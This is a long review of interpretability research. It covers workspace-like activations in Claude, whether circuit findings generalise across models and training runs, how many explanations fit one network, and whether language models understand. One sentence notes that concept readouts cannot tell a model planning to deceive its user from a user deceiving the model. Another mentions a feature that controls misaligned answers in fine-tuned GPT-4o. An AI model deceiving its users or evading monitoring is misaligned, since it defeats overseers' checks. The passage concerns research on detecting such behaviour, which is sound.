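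In one of these tests, Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar to what they call ignition, in which a person's brain activity tips abruptly into one of two states when a stimulus is barely strong enough to notice. They blended the embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ...". In early layers, the activation changed in proportion to the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. Because they measured this without the Jacobian lens, it is good evidence that something changes at that depth. But Gupta and colleagues saw a similar jump when they moved an activation from one weekday to the next, so sharp switching may be common in language models whether or not they have a workspace.

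Dehaene and Naccache were also concerned about capacity. People can hold about three or four items in working memory, but about 25 J-lens vectors are active at once. Further experiments showed that many of these vectors belong to a single topic. When the model read a long list of animals, nearly all the animals on the list soon appeared in the readout, including ones the model had not yet read. When it read unrelated words, only about six of them appeared at any time, and only one or two in any single layer.

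Another test was adapted from studies of how people suppress an automatic response. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and was then asked to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the earlier workspace layers hardly affected its ability to name France when asked for the implied country, but made it wrongly answer "France" about five times as often when asked for a different one. This result is hard to explain if the vector only pushes the model to say "France", since removing it should then have made the word easier to avoid.

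Claude still differs from the brain in important ways. A brain keeps information in its workspace by passing signals around in loops, whereas a transformer passes signals through its layers once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache note that successive layers, and the model's use of its own output as input, may partly make up for the lack of loops. Claude also has no body, and a conversation leaves no lasting memory in its weights.

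### Does the selection produce the result?

The Jacobian lens selects directions that strongly affect what the model says. In their comment, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, raise the concern that this selection could explain some of the directions' other properties. Anthropic's team found that the MLPs in the middle layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and took this as a sign that many parts of the network read them. Butlin and colleagues reply that we should expect a method that looks for influential directions to find ones with large internal effects.

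Of the five properties, the objection is strongest for report, where the researchers expected some relationship by construction. They chose the "Rugby" vector because it makes the model say "Rugby". Subtracting a concept's J-space component removes the part most likely to make the model say the concept's name, so it is not very surprising that what remains scores low.

In silent reasoning, however, a vector chosen because it promotes the word "ant" need not make the model answer 6 to a question about legs. Similarly, one would not expect a vector for the word "French" to change the language in which the model continues a text, but the way researchers selected the vector does not imply its effect on the model's choice of author.

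The "ant" vector might still contain a little of "6". To test this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer. Swapping the concept took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to use the concept before it has computed the answer. Neel Nanda, the third invited commentator, finds this convincing for Claude. But when he repeated the experiment on an open model, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts, so in those cases the concept vector might still contain some of the answer.

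Nanda also suggests why directions for words would be useful for reasoning. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up "basketball" before the text shows whether his sport will matter. Many later computations might need that fact, including some that output the word, so it helps to store the fact along one consistent direction. If so, whether a model can report a concept is a rough guide to whether it can use the concept flexibly, and the lens will miss concepts that have no single-token name. He thinks that most of the lens's advantage over the logit lens on the paper's quantitative tests comes from counting effects on later tokens, because "basketball" is unlikely to come immediately after "Jordan".

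A useful control would be a set of directions that don't correspond to words but have just as large an average effect on the final layer. If the network amplified those directions as much, and swapping them redirected its reasoning equally well, that would cast doubt on the special role of reportable concepts. The researchers compared J-lens vectors with randomly rotated copies and found that no attention heads passed the copies on nearly as faithfully. But rotation preserves the angles between the vectors and not their effect on the output, so this comparison doesn't settle the question.

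Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims of increasing strength: that some representations are available for report and reasoning, that these form one unified stream, and that the stream works like the workspace the theory describes. They consider the evidence strong that such representations exist but inconclusive that they form a unified stream, since different concepts could become available through separate mechanisms. The full theory also requires separate specialised modules. The researchers did not look for these in Claude and do not claim to have found them.

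### Tests on open models

Nanda reports that he reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. He accepts that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives partial access to it. He does not accept every detail of the account, and he expects some not to hold in other models. He takes no strong position on whether this memory resembles a global workspace.

A list of active concepts may leave out how they relate. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the J-space records who did what to whom. They trained linear probes to identify a person's role in sentences like "The doctor treated the nurse" and their reversals, in several grammatical forms. The table gives the probes' accuracy at the end of the sentence; chance is 50%.

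| What the probe read | Qwen 3.6 27B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B (chat version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything except the J-space component | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace with 16 dimensions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space component (16 vectors) | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The models clearly store information about roles, as the role formula fitted to gpt-oss would suggest, but little of it is in the J-space. More flexible probes did not change this. But the probes' high scores don't show that the models have a general direction for "the one who acts". When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probes on some pairs of people and tested them on another pair, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell below chance, even when the probes read the whole stream.

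Their interventions are harder to interpret because a check on the method failed. Pushing activations along a fitted role direction changed the models' assignment of roles no more than pushing them along control directions did. But in the check, swapping "doctor" for "nurse" in the J-space changed the probability of the other person by less than half a percentage point in all three models, and the researchers had required five points. The edits may have been too weak to have any effect, because the researchers edited only one layer, whereas Anthropic's team swapped concepts across a band of layers.

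Removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at the person's name specifically impaired answers about roles in only one of three models, the chat version of Gemma 3 27B. Its accuracy on questions about roles fell from 99% to 74%, while its accuracy on a comparison question stayed at 92%. Removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no such effect. The J-space may therefore matter for roles in some models even though a linear probe can't read the roles from it. Being unable to read the roles is already a problem for monitoring. Dawlah and colleagues point out that a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model, so a list of active words would not distinguish the two.

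### Access and experience

Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, action and report, from phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. The J-space experiments concern only access. Gurnee and colleagues "take no position" on how access relates to experience, and Anthropic likewise says the results don't tell us whether Claude feels anything. Dehaene and Naccache expect the question of experience to disappear once scientists fully understand access. Butlin and colleagues think the results should modestly raise the probability that language models have experiences, but they remain highly uncertain, because a workspace might produce experience only in living tissue or together with other features of the brain. Claude's own descriptions are weak evidence either way. When the researchers removed part of the J-space, Claude described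 its experience in flatter, more mechanical language, but it used the same kind of language to describe the experience of a person who had just opened a letter from a long-lost acquaintance.

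## Whether a finding holds for other inputs, training runs and models

Neel Nanda reproduced the core J-space results on Qwen 3.6 27B, which is evidence that they hold in more than one model. It doesn't show that they hold for every kind of prompt, or that they would still hold if Alibaba retrained Qwen from new random weights or if someone fine-tuned it. People use "generalise" for all four cases, but a finding can hold in one case but not another. For example, Nanda and colleagues checked clock arithmetic on every possible question, yet a similar network can learn the pizza method instead.

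### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses are balanced. In a balanced string, such as "(())", all the parentheses pair up, with each opening one before its closing one. All the unbalanced strings in the training data had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could therefore label every training string correctly by checking the pairing or just by comparing the numbers of opening and closing parentheses.

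The two rules give different results for "())(". The counting rule accepts it because it has two parentheses of each kind. The nesting rule uses a running total that adds 1 for each opening parenthesis and subtracts 1 for each closing one, and it rejects any string whose total drops below zero. The total for this string runs 1, 0, −1, 0, so the nesting rule rejects it.

All 270 models labelled at least 99% of ordinary strings correctly, but they differed widely on strings like "())(". Sixty-six models accepted all of these strings, and 28 rejected at least 90%. Another 18, all with a single layer, classified these strings only by whether they began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have used this rule on ordinary strings, because it would have mislabelled half of the unbalanced ones.

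The researchers used each model's attention on ordinary strings to predict which rule it would follow. In some models, a head's attention at the end of the string separated the positions where the running total was below zero from the rest. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. Of all the models that rejected most of them, 68% had such a head.

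Training settings alone can also predict which rule a model follows. Li and colleagues measured how often each predictor ranked a held-out model that follows the nesting rule above one that doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5. Predictions from depth, width and weight decay scored 0.95, while predictions from the heads scored 0.85. But for combinations of depth and weight decay missing from the predictor's training data, the settings scored 0.54 and the heads 0.73.

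Some of these heads carry out the nesting rule, but others interfere with it. When the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens, models with heads that consistently attended to positions below zero became worse at rejecting the unfamiliar strings, while models with another common type of head became better at it. A head can therefore be a sign that a model follows a rule even if the head itself interferes with that rule.

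Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effect on ordinary strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effect on unfamiliar ones. At least in these models, ablating a head on familiar inputs is a poor guide to what it does on unfamiliar ones.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had more success with causal methods in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. On five tasks, they tried to predict whether Llama 3 8B Instruct would answer correctly after a change that should not matter, such as replacing dollars with lira in a question about prices.

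One task was to choose the right name in sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink. The researchers located the part of the activation that records whether the right name comes first or second. They then copied this part from a new prompt into runs on prompts that the model answers correctly. If the copied part records "first", the model should name the first person in each of those prompts. The more reliably the copied part had this effect, the more likely they thought it was that the model had answered the new prompt correctly.

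Llama's accuracy fell from 98% to 83% when the researchers changed the language of the names. Their method ranked a right answer above a wrong one 99.7% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the model's own confidence. It was the best method in eight of ten such tests, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. It helped less where the mechanism is poorly understood, and it did slightly worse than the model's confidence on ordinary multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

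The two studies predict different things. Huang and colleagues predict whether one model used its usual mechanism on a particular prompt, so examining that mechanism helps. Li and colleagues predict which rule each of many models learned, and a side effect of learning the rule can also reveal this. Their results show that a useful predictor need not be a cause, but not that side effects predict better than causes.

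An explanation can also predict a specific failure. Li and colleagues cite the study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which researchers used attention patterns to design a "visual illusion" for the model.

### Training again and training further

Li and colleagues also analysed 79 models that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model can move the main auxiliary verb to the front ("Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?") or move whichever auxiliary comes first ("Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"). The training sentences fit both rules. The models had the same design and differed essentially only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data.

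All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences, but only 59 had a head that reliably attended to the main auxiliary. A researcher who studied only one of these models would probably have found the head but could not have known that about a quarter of the models lack it. In the parenthesis task, changing only the starting weights or the order of the data shifted accuracy on unfamiliar strings by more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme cases.

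Features from sparse autoencoders also vary between training runs, and few of GPT-2's neurons reappear when researchers retrain it. Li and colleagues expect random variation to matter less in larger models, but not to disappear. That prediction is hard to check for a commercial model, because training one twice would be extremely expensive.

An explanation can also become wrong as training continues. Many of the one-layer models that ended up counting parentheses seem to have judged unfamiliar strings by their first symbol for part of training. They already labelled ordinary strings almost perfectly at that point, so one could not have predicted from their accuracy that the rule would change.

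The evidence that findings still hold after fine-tuning is indirect. The toxic persona feature controlled misaligned answers in several fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, so at least some features keep their effect. But neither that experiment nor the parenthesis study tested a whole circuit before fine-tuning and repeated the same tests afterward.

### Whether large models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even if they differ in architecture, in training data, or in whether they process text or images.

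Researchers can't compare two models' activations number by number, because the models may have different dimensions and may use them differently. They instead give both models the same inputs and compare how each arranges them. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) makes a table for each model of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, then measures how well the tables match. Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) compares only which inputs are close together. If A(i) and B(i) are the sets of k inputs closest to input i in the two models, the score over n inputs is

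(1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

With k = 3, suppose the closest words to "cat" are "dog", "kitten" and "tiger" in one model, and "dog", "kitten" and "milk" in the other. Two of the three match, so the score for "cat" is 2/3.

Early results showed that more capable models had more similar representations. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues found two ways larger models can score higher without being more alike. Even unrelated activations get a similarity score above zero, and this score depends on the models' width. When researchers report the best match between any two layers, deeper models also give them more pairs to choose from. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

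Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by comparing the scores with those recomputed after shuffling which inputs corresponded. After this correction, the rise in CKA and other global measures with model size largely disappeared, but the rise in neighbourhood measures remained. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models increasingly represent the same things as close to each other. This is weaker than the original hypothesis, because models with the same neighbours can still differ in overall geometry.

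*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* notes that the two kinds of measure also compare different things, so the difference may not be simply between local and global structure. If a word's three nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 3 in one model and 1, 10 and 100 in another, mKNN counts a perfect match, because it checks only which words are the nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues did find that models agreed on neighbours but not on the distances to them.

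Finding exactly the same structure in two models would not show that they compute in the same way. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B both arrange the days of the week in a circle, but Mistral is much better at working out, for example, which day is two days after Monday.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

It is harder to tell whether a finding holds in a second model if several incompatible explanations fit the first. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network so small that they could check every circuit in it. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

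The researchers first ran every possible part of the network by itself and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for logical operations that matched its neurons' activations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if 0.5 counts as "on" and AND if 0.5 counts as "off". On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

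They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To pass the test, swapping those neurons' activations between inputs had to change the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed, and the researchers found 159 ways to place them in the network.

These numbers are so high partly because XOR has only four combinations of inputs, and many explanations can fit all four. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to do several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, though it stopped falling after four operations. But widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000.

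They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They acknowledge that language models may be different, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem should disappear at scale. On Yavuz's riddles, two separate groups of neurons could each reverse a model's preference, which suggests that the problem doesn't disappear completely.

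### When any algorithm fits any network

Swapping activations is an even weaker test if researchers can read the activations any way they choose. When information is spread over many neurons, they use an invertible function, called an alignment map, to express a layer's activations in new coordinates, some of which stand for the proposed algorithm's variables. They swap those coordinates between two inputs, convert the result back into activations, and check whether the model's output matches the output the algorithm would give.

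Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any invertible function is allowed, every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- At every layer, there is some activation that would produce each possible output.
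- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

If every input produces a different activation, the activation identifies the input. An unrestricted map can therefore determine the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and produce an activation that leads to the required output. A perfect match between the algorithm and the network is then no evidence of how the network does the task.

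Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice, using the task with two names and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible map, the models matched the algorithm perfectly on held-out sentences even when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task. With only linear maps, which can rotate or reflect the activations, the 410-million-parameter model came close to a perfect match only once it was fully trained.

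Restricting the maps makes the test informative because the test can then fail. A rotation cannot store a table of inputs. If a rotation works on a trained model but not on a random one, training must have arranged the activations in a way that suits the algorithm. Hewitt and Liang gave a similar reason for preferring simple probes. But linear maps will miss anything the model stores nonlinearly, and researchers have no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

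The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but researchers may not be able to learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues tested one algorithm against a small network that compares pairs of vectors. It matched the network only about half the time, whichever kind of map they used. They think even their flexible map was not powerful enough.

### Whether one explanation is enough

Some researchers would accept several explanations if each helps them predict or control the model. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view and compare it with physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues defended their patching method on similar grounds when Makelov and colleagues argued that it could produce illusions.

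This reply works when the explanations agree on every case that matters, but they may agree only on the inputs that researchers have tested. Counting and nesting describe the parenthesis models equally well until the models are tested on a string like "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is not properly nested. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from translation, where a model might respond to gender directly or use a person's profession as a proxy. The evidence for both explanations can be reproducible, so researchers need to test unfamiliar data on which the predictions differ to learn which explanation to act on.

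Having several explanations can also make it harder to remove an ability from a model. If two circuits are each sufficient for the ability, deleting one may leave it intact.

### What a claim should report

Barez and colleagues propose that researchers evaluate every mechanistic claim in five ways:

| Dimension | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | whether the components a method rates as important have large effects when changed |
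| Completeness | how much of the behaviour the components explain, and for which inputs |
| Stability | whether the result survives new random seeds, different settings and paraphrased prompts |
| Causal validity | whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour |
| Human interpretability | whether people predict or repair the model better with the explanation than without it |

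If M is the model's performance on the behaviour, two of the causal measures are

necessity = 1 − (M with the components replaced / M of the whole model)

sufficiency = M with everything else replaced / M of the whole model

Suppose a model scores 0.9 on a target behaviour. Its score falls to 0.27 when researchers replace a circuit's activations with reference values, and to 0.72 when they replace all the other activations instead. The circuit's necessity is 0.7, the fraction of the original score lost in the first test, and its sufficiency is 0.8, the fraction kept in the second. Specificity is the circuit's effect on the target behaviour divided by its total effect on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. If replacing the circuit lowers the target score by 0.63 and one control score by 0.07, the specificity is 0.63/0.70, or 0.9.

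Barez and colleagues also ask researchers to compare results with simple baselines, such as random directions and single neurons, and to report failures. They acknowledge that some thresholds are arbitrary and that testing all five dimensions takes substantial resources. Most of their stability tests repeat the interpretability method on the same model. A feature could pass these tests and still be missing from a second model trained in the same way, so claims about models in general also need to be tested across several training runs.

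*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tests whether researchers can use a model's internals to predict how well its success generalises. Entrants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, such as new side lengths for a triangle. They must predict whether the model will still solve most of the altered versions. The competition uses 180 problems, 30 of them kept private for the final test.

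Because the organisers score entries by accuracy, a team could win with a signal that isn't part of the model's mechanism, like some of the attention heads in the parenthesis models. In the organisers' preliminary tests on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a probe was right 58.37% of the time and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while reasoning was right 69.23% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both results varied considerably between subsets of the data, so the probe's advantage over guessing is very uncertain.

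## From internal structure to claims of understanding

Even a model that solved every altered version of a mathematics problem might not understand the mathematics. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses an imaginary machine to argue that good behaviour can't settle such questions, because how a system produces its answers also matters.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Block's machine holds typed conversations of up to an hour. People can type only a limited amount in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the person answers with C, it looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on.

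The machine would reply as sensibly as a person, but Block thought it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the only intelligence involved is that of the programmers who wrote the replies. Block was writing about intelligence, but the example works equally well for understanding, since the machine could discuss chess or grief for an hour just by matching text.

Nobody could build Block's machine. Suppose there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The list of conversations would then need (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. But a language model with a trillion (10¹²) weights can't contain such a list, so it must be doing something else in most conversations. Block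 also imagined a smaller machine that combines some stored conversations with a bag of tricks, which is closer to what sceptics suspect of language models.

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe how BERT, an early Google language model, gave misleadingly good answers on a test of reasoning about arguments. It did almost as well as people. One argument held that felons should be allowed to vote, since someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The model had to choose which statement fit the argument: "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony." Researchers found that words such as "not" helped predict the right choice. When they changed the test to remove this clue, BERT did no better than guessing.

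A better behavioural test showed that BERT relied on a shortcut, without anyone looking inside the model. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, likewise argues that his machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. But researchers could remove BERT's shortcut only after they had noticed it. Mitchell and Krakauer warn that models trained on billions or trillions of words may use correlations too subtle for people to notice. Examining a model's internals gives researchers another way to find such correlations.

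### The argument from internal models

Interpretability findings suggest the following argument:

1. To understand a subject is to have an internal model of it and to use that model flexibly.
2. Some networks have internal states whose structure matches a subject's.
3. Interventions show that these states drive the networks' answers.
4. So these networks understand the subject to some degree.

Othello-GPT, the network trained on lists of Othello moves, is the standard example. Probes can read the board from its activations, and editing the encoded board changes which moves the network predicts.

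The definition of understanding in this argument has wide support. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, trace it through a philosophical tradition that includes Wittgenstein, who described understanding as "seeing connections". Mitchell and Krakauer similarly hold that people understand through concepts, which are mental models of cause and effect that let them predict, generalise and work out what would have happened otherwise. For example, someone who knows how the streets connect, rather than just one memorised route, can find another way to work when a road closes.

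*Understanding Understanding* (2024) instead defines understanding in terms of questions, answers and explanations. Block's machine would satisfy such a definition for any subject that people can discuss in an hour, unless the definition also considers how a system produces its answers.

Pafla and colleagues deny that understanding consists of internal models. They cite a baseball fielder who catches a high ball by running so that the ball stays at a particular position in his or her field of view, without computing where it will land. In their account, understanding is a practical grip on situations, which people maintain and repair through action, often with tools and with one another.

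The fielder example shows that a skill may not require an internal model. That alone doesn't defeat the argument, which relies only on the claim that having such a model and using it flexibly is enough for understanding. A stronger objection is that a system might have a detailed model, use it well, and still not understand because nothing connects the model to the world.

### Meaning learned from text alone

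Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text has no way to learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what people use the expressions to convey. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents, then

M ⊆ E × I

M is therefore a set of pairs (e, i), such as the words "Open the window!" and the speaker's wish that someone open an actual window. Understanding e means working out i. Text contains only e, so in Bender and Koller's view a system trained only on text can't learn how e relates to i.

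They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns. It then cuts the cable and pretends to be B. The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote that, but it couldn't pick out a coconut among other objects. When a bear chases A and she asks how to defend herself with only some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer.

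Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chat models give sensible advice, so bad answers can no longer support the objection. One could respond that the octopus read only two people's messages, while a language model has read a great deal about bears and sticks. Either way, good advice doesn't refute the central claim that text can't connect the word "coconut" to coconuts.

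One reply is that connections between words supply much of their meaning. Mitchell and Krakauer quote researchers who think language models probably capture important aspects of meaning because meaning arises from "conceptual role". For example, understanding "bachelor" largely means knowing its links to "man" and "unmarried", and text is full of such links. This reply is more convincing for some subjects than for others. Mitchell and Krakauer give "tickle" as a word that people understand through a sensation, which a language model has never had. Arithmetic involves no comparable sensation. Bender and Koller themselves accept that people can communicate about abstract things such as bank accounts and computer file systems.

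Othello-GPT is a useful test because its position resembles that of the octopus. It was trained only on lists of moves, yet it recovered the state of the board. Text-like data can therefore contain enough information to reconstruct something outside the text. But the network recovered only a structure, and any set of 64 cells with the same rules would have produced the same lists. Its training data doesn't connect that structure to black and white discs on a table, just as the cable messages don't connect the word "coconut" to actual coconuts for the octopus.

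Another reply is that a model's internal states can misrepresent things, which many philosophers consider necessary for a state to be about anything. Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument by Mollo and Millière that training gives internal states a function because it keeps the states that help the model succeed. If a feature's function is to represent the Golden Gate Bridge, it is in error when it is active for something else, as when steering made Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as the bridge. A critic could answer that training selected the feature for predicting text about the bridge, which is not the same as tracking the bridge itself.

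Bender and Koller's argument also applies only to systems trained solely to predict text. Developers now train many models on images and on ratings of the models' answers too. These models have at least some of the links that the octopus lacked.

### When the match comes from the researcher

Beckmann and Queloz discuss an objection based on climate models. A climate model may have no variable for jet streams, but a classifier with the right background knowledge could still find them in its numbers. Nobody would conclude that the climate model understands jet streams. The objection is that researchers may find a board in Othello-GPT in the same way, by supplying the idea of a board themselves.

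Their first answer is that a linear probe can read the whole board, so the network stores it in a simple form. Researchers had to relabel the discs before this worked. The second set of labels fitted almost perfectly, which is hard to attribute to luck, although anyone who tries enough labels will eventually find some that fit.

Beckmann and Queloz also argue that the network's internal layout resembles the board. An ordinary program could store neighbouring squares at unrelated memory addresses and use separate rules to determine adjacency. They took the probe directions for all the squares and plotted them along the two axes on which they varied most. Neighbouring squares appeared next to each other in a rough grid. But Li and colleagues had seen a weaker, more jumbled version of this pattern with probes trained on random projections of the moves, so the method itself may create part of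 the grid. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge this and did not test whether the network uses the layout.

The interventions are much better evidence. Beckmann and Queloz cite work by Yetman and by Williams (2026), who hold that a feature represents something only if it helps to cause the model's behaviour towards that thing and explains why the behaviour succeeds. Othello-GPT's internal board meets this standard for legal moves, even in positions that no game can reach. Pafla and colleagues warn that researchers may mistake their own abstractions for the model's. This warning applies more strongly where there have been few interventions, as with Llama 2's map of places.

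The climate example also raises a harder objection. A climate model stores wind speeds explicitly, and changing them changes its forecast. Its internal states therefore match part of the world and drive its answers, but few people would say it understands wind. One difference is that programmers put the equations into the climate model, much as Block's programmers put in the replies, while Othello-GPT learned to track the board on its own. The other possible difference is flexible use of internal states, but the evidence for that is weaker.

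### How flexibly networks use their models

Othello-GPT uses its internal board differently depending on the games it was trained on. Li and colleagues changed the encoded state of one square at a time and measured how much this lowered the probability of the network's top move. When the network was trained on random games, only the squares that made the move legal mattered, but when it was trained on championship games, distant squares mattered too. For example, the state of C2 affected the probability of C7, a move that was legal because it would flip a disc on D6.

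Beckmann and Queloz take this as a sign that the network treats the position as a connected whole, as expert players do. The measurements are also consistent with the network having learned which moves experts tend to play when certain squares are occupied, without any grasp of why.

Narrow rules also help produce Othello-GPT's representation of the board. Beckmann and Queloz describe work by Lin and colleagues (2024), who found a rule that updates particular squares only when someone plays A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Other neurons track how far the game has progressed and make edge moves more likely late in the game. On new tasks, Othello models tended to rely on which moves were legal rather than on the state of the board.

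An unreliable mechanism can also override a sound one. In studies of syllogisms that Beckmann and Queloz cite, researchers found a circuit that follows the logical form correctly, alongside mechanisms that respond to whether the statements are plausible. Models were less likely to accept the argument that apples are "vegetations", vegetations are "institutions", and so some apples are institutions than the argument that apples are edible fruits, edible fruits are fruits, and so some apples are fruits. Both arguments are valid, provided that apples exist. Someone who found only the logical circuit would overestimate how well the model reasons.

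### From one mechanism to an ability

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, discusses this gap for grammar. Finding a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects doesn't show that the circuit applies a general rule. A circuit that applies one should also work with rare nouns, unfamiliar sentence structures, and many words between the noun and the verb. The study of agreement neurons in Llama 3.1 8B used only four sentence templates, so it leaves most of these questions open.

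The survey concludes that models have reusable mechanisms for some grammatical behaviour, but that these depend on how often words and patterns occur in training. Models learn common words and short patterns first, and rarer words and long-distance relations later. However, a collection of memorised phrases would not explain why attention heads from the circuit that chooses between two names also take part in other tasks with a similar structure.

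Researchers can also control a behaviour without finding the ability behind it. In multilingual models, changing fewer than 1% of neurons can substantially alter which language the model writes in. But according to the survey, manipulating these neurons did not reliably improve performance on reasoning and question-answering tests in languages with little training data.

### Three kinds of understanding

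Beckmann and Queloz think it is a mistake to ask whether language models understand, as if there were a single answer. They distinguish three kinds of understanding and connect each with a kind of mechanism:

| Kind | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | different appearances of one thing | a feature for eyes that responds to the word in several languages and to the colon in ":)" |
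| State-of-the-world | facts about things, including facts that change | Michael Jordan and basketball; the discs on an Othello board |
| Principled | many facts under one rule | the circuit that adds modulo 113 with angles |

A model could have the first kind without the others. It might recognise Michael Jordan under many descriptions but not link him to basketball. It could also store thousands of sums without having the rule that produces them. Induction heads continue any repeated sequence, but Beckmann and Queloz don't count them as principled understanding because the heads don't connect facts.

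Beckmann and Queloz's clearest case of principled understanding is the circuit for modular addition, which comes from a tiny network with one task and stays the same after training. They therefore separate "crystallised" understanding, which a model acquires in training, from "fluid" understanding, which means finding a new principle while working on a new problem. They test for the fluid kind with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. They report that language models usually do worse than people on these puzzles, but that has changed for the original version. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that this model scored 97.5% on it. By Block's reasoning, the score alone doesn't show whether the model finds principles or relies on shortcuts.

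### Mixed mechanisms

Sceptics can accept all of these experimental results and still deny that language models understand. Beckmann and Queloz cite critics who describe these models as combining heuristics, "program templates" or "procedural knowledge". If Llama 3 adds numbers using hundreds of neurons that apply narrow rules, and even the Othello model's representation of the board comes partly from such rules, there may be nothing further in the model to call understanding.

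Researchers can, however, partly separate a model's general mechanisms from its memorised material. Merullo and colleagues (2025), whose work Beckmann and Queloz describe, estimated how much small changes to different weights raise a model's average loss. Changing a weight that helps with nearly every text raises the average a lot, while changing one that only helps to recite a particular poem greatly affects that poem but barely affects the average. When the researchers removed components that had little effect on the average, the model became much worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions about a passage it was given.

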